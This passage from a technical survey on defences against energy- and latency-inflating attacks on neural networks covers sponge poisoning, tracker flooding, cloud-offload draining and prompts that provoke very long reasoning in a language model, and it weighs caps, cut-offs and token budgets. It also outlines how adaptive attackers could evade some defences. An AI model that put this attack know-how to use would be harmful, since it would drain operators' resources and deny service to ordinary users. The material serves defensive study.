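In te Lintelo and colleagues' tests, "adaptive" means that the defender knows how the attack works, but the attacker does not know about the defence. Gu and colleagues point out that no one has tested pruning against an attacker who adapts to it either. The closest test they describe is of twelve filters that clean up input images before a small model decides whether to pass them to a larger one. Attackers who took the filters into account defeated all twelve.

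An attacker who expects a defender to clip or prune positive biases could keep every raised bias below zero. The attacker would lose some of the possible energy increase, but of the three edits, only negative noise could still reverse the rest.

An attacker can also hide the change in batch normalisation's stored mean, μ. In a channel with γ = 1 and v = 1, lowering μ by 0.5 has the same effect as raising the bias β by 0.5. The biases would then match the clean model's, so clipping or pruning them would leave the change in place.

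A defender can counter this version by running ordinary images through the model and recalculating the stored means layer by layer. This takes no training and would bring μ back close to its proper value. The attacker would then have to go back to changing β, which a defender can at least look for.

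## Can a system limit the cost without detecting the attack?

A designer can limit the energy, time or computation that the system may use for each answer. Unlike pruning biases, which helps only if the attacker changed them, this limit applies however the attacker increased the work. The system enforces it for every input without having to detect which ones are hostile, but a legitimate input that needs more than the limit allows gets a worse answer or none.

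### Planning for a network without zeros

Attacks on activation sparsity cannot raise the energy ratio above 1. A designer who sizes the battery, power supply and cooling for a ratio of 1 has therefore allowed for the worst attack of this kind.

This approach requires spare capacity, between 30% and 59% for the clean networks that Cinà and colleagues measured. If the network accounts for 30% of a device's energy use, a 59% increase in the network's energy use raises the device's total by about 18%. Zero-skipping still saves energy on ordinary inputs, but the designer can't use those savings to justify a smaller battery.

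Designing for the worst case becomes wasteful when a network has very many zeros. A phone designed this way for a language model with about 90% zeros would lose much of the benefit of using a sparse model.

Processing time also needs a limit on chips that skip whole cycles. For systems with deadlines, such as a self-driving car's vision system, Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing for worst-case performance and providing a fallback if necessary. They cite draft safety standards under which a car that cannot determine what to do slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver.

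The maximum ratio in the simulator is 1. On a real chip, the ratio may go slightly above 1, because looking for zeros and recording their positions also takes energy. The designer can find the chip's real maximum by running the network on artificial data with no zeros and measuring the power.

### Stopping a run that goes over budget

A system can also stop a computation that uses too much time or energy. Shumailov and colleagues propose setting a cut-off before deployment, based on measurements of the time or energy that natural inputs need. An input that exceeds the cut-off gets an error message. They do not report a test of this defence.

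An energy cut-off should work best where hostile inputs use far more energy than ordinary ones. Sponge examples raised one translation model's energy use by a factor of about 28, so a cut-off at twice the average would remove most of the increase. For image classifiers, sponge examples added at most 3%, which is too small a gap for a cut-off to work well. On ResNet-18, a cut-off 5% above the average would let a typical sponge example through, although it would lower the theoretical maximum increase from 15% to 5%. A tighter cut-off would start to reject ordinary photographs, which is also a problem with density alarms.

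By the time the system stops processing an input, it has used the whole budget for that input and produced no answer. If the user's program automatically tries again, the energy use doubles. An attacker who can alter other people's inputs could also use the cut-off to deny them answers.

A cut-off in joules or milliseconds set on one machine could be useless on another. Shumailov and colleagues found that energy use and running time sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations. Counting multiplications or tokens avoids this problem, but the count has to be converted into energy separately for each device.

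Many online services already limit the number of requests per user, but this does little against sponge examples, which increase the energy used by each request rather than the number of requests.

### Limiting active neurons in each layer

A designer could instead cap the number of non-zero activations each layer passes on. The chip would keep the largest ones and set the rest to zero, which would limit the next layer's work to a known maximum and, unlike a cut-off, still produce an answer.

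In the toy layer with ten activations, a limit of six nonzero activations would remove exactly the two values of 0.01 that the attacker added. Sponge poisoning also tends to produce very small activations, so this kind of limit looks well suited to countering it.

An attacker who knew about the limit could make the unwanted activations larger than some useful ones. The layer would then discard those useful ones, and the attack would reduce accuracy instead of raising energy use. A sponge-poisoned network may also have learned to rely on its extra activations, in which case the limit would hurt accuracy even without an adaptive attacker.

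Finding the largest values takes work too. In the first layer of VGG-16, the chip would have to rank 65,536 activations, at least roughly, for every small picture. Keeping the first non-zero values it reaches would take less work, but it could discard everything from the bottom of the picture.

The survey by Gu and colleagues lists no such limit among its defences, so the limit's effect on energy use and the resulting loss of accuracy are unknown. The limit differs from the thresholded ReLU that Krithivasan and colleagues tested, which removes small values but doesn't restrict how many remain.

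### Constant-time execution

Constant-time software takes the same amount of time for every input. Engineers use it mainly to stop attackers from learning secrets by timing a computation. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to ReLU and four smooth activation functions on a small ARM processor.

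An ordinary program for ReLU compares a number with zero and then follows one of two paths, which may take different times. A constant-time program computes both possible results and selects one with a mask of 32 bits, either all zeros or all ones, so the processor executes the same instructions either way. For ReLU itself, though, the compiler already produced code with regular timing. The smooth functions share one fixed formula, a ratio of two polynomials that approximates the hyperbolic tangent. Filler operations make the faster functions as slow as the slowest.

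All five functions took 108 processor cycles for every input tested. In a version with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, each took 88. Constant time slows ReLU the most, because on its own it needs little more than a comparison. It did not slow the smooth functions, because their approximations ran faster than the standard mathematical library's versions.

The result depends on the compiler as well as the program. Tyvodar and colleagues checked that the masked selection survived three optimisation levels, but warn that optimising a whole program at once may break it.

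This work does not protect against energy-increasing attacks, because ReLU still outputs zeros and the next layer can still skip them. Making the whole network constant-time would require performing every multiplication by zero. That would set the energy ratio to 1 for every input, much as replacing ReLU with a smoother function would. Planning for the worst case protects the battery just as well and keeps the energy savings on ordinary inputs.

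Constant time does not guarantee constant energy. A chip that uses gating but does not skip cycles can take the same time on every input and still use more energy under attack.

### Where does the limit have to go?

Networks that stop early on easy inputs also have a built-in maximum energy use, because an attacker can at most make them run all their layers. For attacks that add detected objects or generated tokens, the maximum is often much higher or depends entirely on the settings, so explicit limits matter more against these attacks.

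Object detectors show why it matters where a limit is placed. A detector proposes thousands of candidate boxes, many around the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression then compares the boxes and discards near-duplicates. Some attacks slow this step by filling the picture with phantom boxes.

In their survey, Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit what enters a computationally heavy stage, from emission caps, which limit what leaves it. If 8,000 candidate boxes enter and none overlap, a simple program makes about 32 million comparisons. An admission cap that lets in only the 1,000 most confident boxes reduces this to about 500,000. An emission cap that reports only the ten best boxes after all 32 million comparisons does not reduce the computation in that stage.

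The best-known result for caps in object detection comes from *Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025), which tested an emission cap by lowering the maximum number of reported detections from 300 to 10. Under four attacks, the number of boxes fell from 152–300 to 6–8. This drop was guaranteed, since the software could not report more than ten. Gu and colleagues point out that the software applies the limit after non-maximum suppression, so the result does not show that that step ran any faster. A limit of ten would also discard real cars and pedestrians on a busy street.

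The same evaluation offers better evidence for admission caps. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, passes up to 25,000 candidates to non-maximum suppression, while the later YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000. Timing this step on artificial sets of boxes gave estimates that, on an ordinary processor, it could take up to 2 seconds for YOLOv5 but less than half a second for YOLOv8. Gu and colleagues found no study that varied the admission cap and measured the running time under a real attack.

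### A cap inside an object tracker

Researchers have tested admission caps in object tracking, the step after detection. A tracker keeps a list of objects, called tracks, and matches them with the boxes in each new video frame. If no box matches a track, the tracker keeps it for a while in case the object reappears.

The SlowTrack attack fills the tracker's list of objects with phantoms. Even if the detector reports at most 500 boxes per frame, the list can grow towards 15,000 tracks when the tracker keeps lost objects for 30 frames. The tracker compares tracks with boxes, so its work grows with both numbers, and a cap on the detector's output limits only the number of boxes.

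*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) places caps inside the tracker, ByteTrack, which matches tracks to boxes in three stages. Each stage has one cap on the number of tracks and another on the number of boxes, both slightly above the level that ordinary video exceeded in 1% of frames. The three stages can then compare at most 24 × 20, 4 × 19 and 2 × 4 pairs, or 564 per frame.

TrackShield also limits new tracks when its alarm goes off and, if the alarm persists, deletes tracks that are new, rarely matched or uncertain. The table shows each part's effect on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles.

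| Input and defence | Average number of tracks | Average tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Ordinary video, full TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, alarm-based responses only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

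The caps alone cut tracking time by 91%, without needing to detect an attack. Most frames still narrowly missed the 50-millisecond deadline. With the caps, the whole pipeline took about 51 milliseconds on average, most of it in the detector. It took no more than 58.4 milliseconds in 99% of frames, so almost all frames would have met a 60-millisecond deadline.

The caps did not stop the list of tracks from growing. In this version of the tracker, many tracks that the cap excludes from matching never expire, so their number rises steadily throughout the attack. A longer test would have given a higher average than 489.7 and probably a longer tracking time. The full method solves this by deleting tracks, but it needs the alarm to do so. Letting excluded tracks expire after 30 frames might have a similar effect without an alarm, although Gu and colleagues did not test this.

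### Fast but nearly blind

TrackShield keeps the tracker on time but does not make it useful during an attack. In a separate accuracy test, the undefended tracker missed 8,263 of 12,075 real objects (counted once per frame) and reported 189,508 false ones. With the full defence, false reports fell to 36, but the tracker missed 12,047 real objects, or 99.8%. The caps admit the boxes with the highest confidence scores first, and the attack gives its phantom boxes high scores. The pruning rule also deletes every new track while the alarm persists, whether the object is real or not.

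Gu and colleagues argue that a timely but poor answer gives the rest of the vehicle a chance to react, while a stalled tracker leaves it working with old information. This holds only if the vehicle can identify the answer as poor. Otherwise, it could treat an almost empty list of objects as an empty road.

The caps could provide a warning, since at least one took effect in every attacked frame. But they also took effect in 11.2% of ordinary frames in the accuracy test, so the vehicle would have to wait for several capped frames in a row before switching to a fallback.

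On ordinary video, the full defence missed 147 more real objects than the undefended tracker, about 1.2% of the total. The tracking score collapsed at the most sensitive alarm setting because the pruning rule was active almost constantly.

The defence can also do harm when the attack has little effect. On one crowded street scene, the attack raised the average number of tracks only from 41.5 to 50.2 and slowed the pipeline by 6%, but TrackShield still cut the list of tracks to four.

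Even an attacker who knows the caps cannot make the matching stages exceed 564 pairs per frame, but can look for a stage without a cap. Gu and colleagues found one when they added their defence to another tracker, BoT-SORT, which also compares the appearance of objects. The defence cut tracking time under attack from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame, compared with 0.11 seconds on ordinary video. Almost all of the remaining time was spent analysing the appearance of every detected box, before the cap applied. Gu and colleagues have not tested attacks designed to exploit such gaps.

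### Token limits for language models

For a language model, a limit on the length of the answer acts as both kinds of cap, because stopping after 4,000 tokens also stops the computation. It does not cover the computation used to process the prompt, which needs a separate limit.

The system has to enforce the limit itself rather than rely on the model to be brief. Asking a model to reason briefly shortened its answers by about 48% in one study that Gu and colleagues cite, and adjusting another model's parameters shortened its reasoning on school mathematics from 741 to 225 tokens. Both methods save money on ordinary questions, but neither guarantees a maximum length when someone is trying to provoke a long answer.

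*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two detection checks on the model Qwen3-32B against an attack that provokes very long reasoning. A check of the prompt missed 99.8% of hostile requests, a check of the first 2,000 tokens of the answer missed 98.7%, and the two together still missed 98.4%. The checks raised few false alarms (none on simple factual questions and 1.1% on competition mathematics), so stricter settings might catch more attacks. The result applies only to these checks.

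Liu and colleagues also simulated a server on which 10% of requests were hostile. The table shows how many ordinary requests it completed per minute under different token limits.

| Maximum answer length | Ordinary requests per minute, no attack → attack | Loss | Computing time used by hostile requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.65 → 6.90 | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 tokens | 8.69 → 5.73 | 34.1% | 43.0% |
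| 16,000 tokens | 7.89 → 4.36 | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 8.52 → 4.28 | 49.8% | 64.3% |

Lowering the token limit from 32,000 to 4,000 substantially reduced the loss. The two detectors together would have stopped only 1.6% of the hostile requests, so nearly all of the loss would have remained.

Hostile requests replaced some ordinary ones, so the number of ordinary requests would have fallen by about 10% even if every request had used the same resources. The long answers to hostile requests used more resources, which caused a further fall of about 21% at the lowest limit and 44% at the highest.

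The simulated server also handled one request at a time, whereas real servers process many together. The figures without an attack vary by several percent with no clear pattern, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Who pays for the limit?

The ordinary requests in this simulation were simple factual questions, which Qwen3-32B answered using about 1,400 tokens on average. A limit of 4,000 tokens would seldom affect them, so the simulation does not show the main disadvantage of a low limit. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the same model used about 12,700 tokens on average. A limit of 4,000 or even 8,000 would cut off many of those answers before the model reached a solution.

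The hostile prompts led to about 24,000 tokens on average, only twice as many as the competition problems, so no single limit can block most of the extra work without also cutting off difficult but legitimate questions. Liu and colleagues note that providers often allow 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for this reason, and the attack does the most damage in that range.

A provider could give each customer a total budget instead. Customers would still get long answers to occasional hard questions, but anyone who sent only such questions would soon use up their budget. Attackers could get around this limit by opening many accounts.

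*GateDrain* (2026), as Gu and colleagues describe it in their survey, studies a system in which a small model on a device answers easy image queries and passes uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. The attack raised the share of queries sent to the cloud from 46% to almost 100%. Budgets for each sender protected logged-in users but did not limit the total from many fake senders. Adding one shared budget for all untrusted senders cut the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, 52.1% of legitimate requests from users who had not logged in were then refused, up from 2.8%. The small model answered the refused queries, so accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

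A cap can do more harm than the attack it prevents. *TrackFlood* (2026), also covered by the survey, describes a cap on the objects passed from a detector to a tracker. The cap nearly removed a slowdown of 8% to 17%, but it let through only 42% to 67% of the objects detected in ordinary video. A vehicle that can tolerate a 17% slowdown would be safer without that cap.

Limiting each stage of a system separately does not guarantee a limit on the whole system. *AESOP* (2026) attacked a chain of several models with limited buffers and other protections added. According to Gu and colleagues, the system could then either process almost nothing (0.006 inputs per second instead of 0.578) or discard 96.7% of its data.

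### Robust training and input filters

Some defences reduce the extra computation that hostile inputs cause but don't cap it. One such defence is to train a detector on attacked images so that it produces fewer phantom boxes. Gu and colleagues report that *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) used this method to raise a detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on another Jetson computer.

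Input filters try to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reaches the network. DefQ, a defence for networks that can stop early, uses specially tuned JPEG compression, which a camera can apply as part of its normal processing. In its tests, at least 85% of attacked pictures exited the network early again. In another study that Gu and colleagues cite, randomly resizing pictures cut the time for non-maximum suppression by 90%.

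The attackers in these results did not plan for the filter. The DefQ paper suggested that such filters would also work against adaptive attacks, but the later *GateDrain* experiments suggest otherwise. In those experiments, adaptive attackers defeated twelve filters, including ordinary JPEG compression, and again sent at least 99.8% of pictures to the cloud. DefQ was not one of the twelve.

Filters are also poorly suited to stopping attacks on sparsity. An almost uniform image has no fine pattern to remove, and JPEG compression would, if anything, make it more uniform. A photograph that naturally produces dense activations has no alteration for a filter to remove.

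### How much does the whole system slow down?

A large slowdown in one stage may hardly matter if that stage was fast to begin with. Suppose a stage normally takes a share f of the total time, and an attack makes it A times as slow. The other stages still take 1 − f, and the attacked one now takes f·A. The total time, relative to normal, is

1 − f + f·A = 1 + f(A − 1).

If the stage normally takes 5% of the response time and the attack makes it take 20 times as long, the total response time becomes 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95 times the original.

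The TrackShield measurements fit this formula. On ordinary video, tracking takes about 8% of the time per frame. The attack made tracking take about 43 times as long, which gives a total time per frame of roughly 4.4 times the ordinary one, close to the measured 4.48.

A designer can also use the formula to choose a cap. If the deadline is 1.5 times the normal total, the slowdown that a stage with a 5% share can reach without missing it is

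A = 1 + (1.5 − 1)/0.05 = 11.

An admission cap that keeps this stage below 11 times its normal time is enough, and a tighter one would discard legitimate work for no benefit. If the stage normally took half the total time, the cap would have to keep it below twice its normal time.

The same calculation works for energy. The largest energy increase in simulations of sponge poisoning was 57%, so A = 1.57. In a camera that spends 30% of its energy on the network, total energy use would rise by about 17%. If the network uses only 5%, the increase would be less than 3%.

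The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that requests do not wait for each other. On a busy shared server, a moderate increase in work can create a long queue. In the *GateDrain* experiments, the attack raised demand on the cloud model by a factor of 2.16, but the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived.
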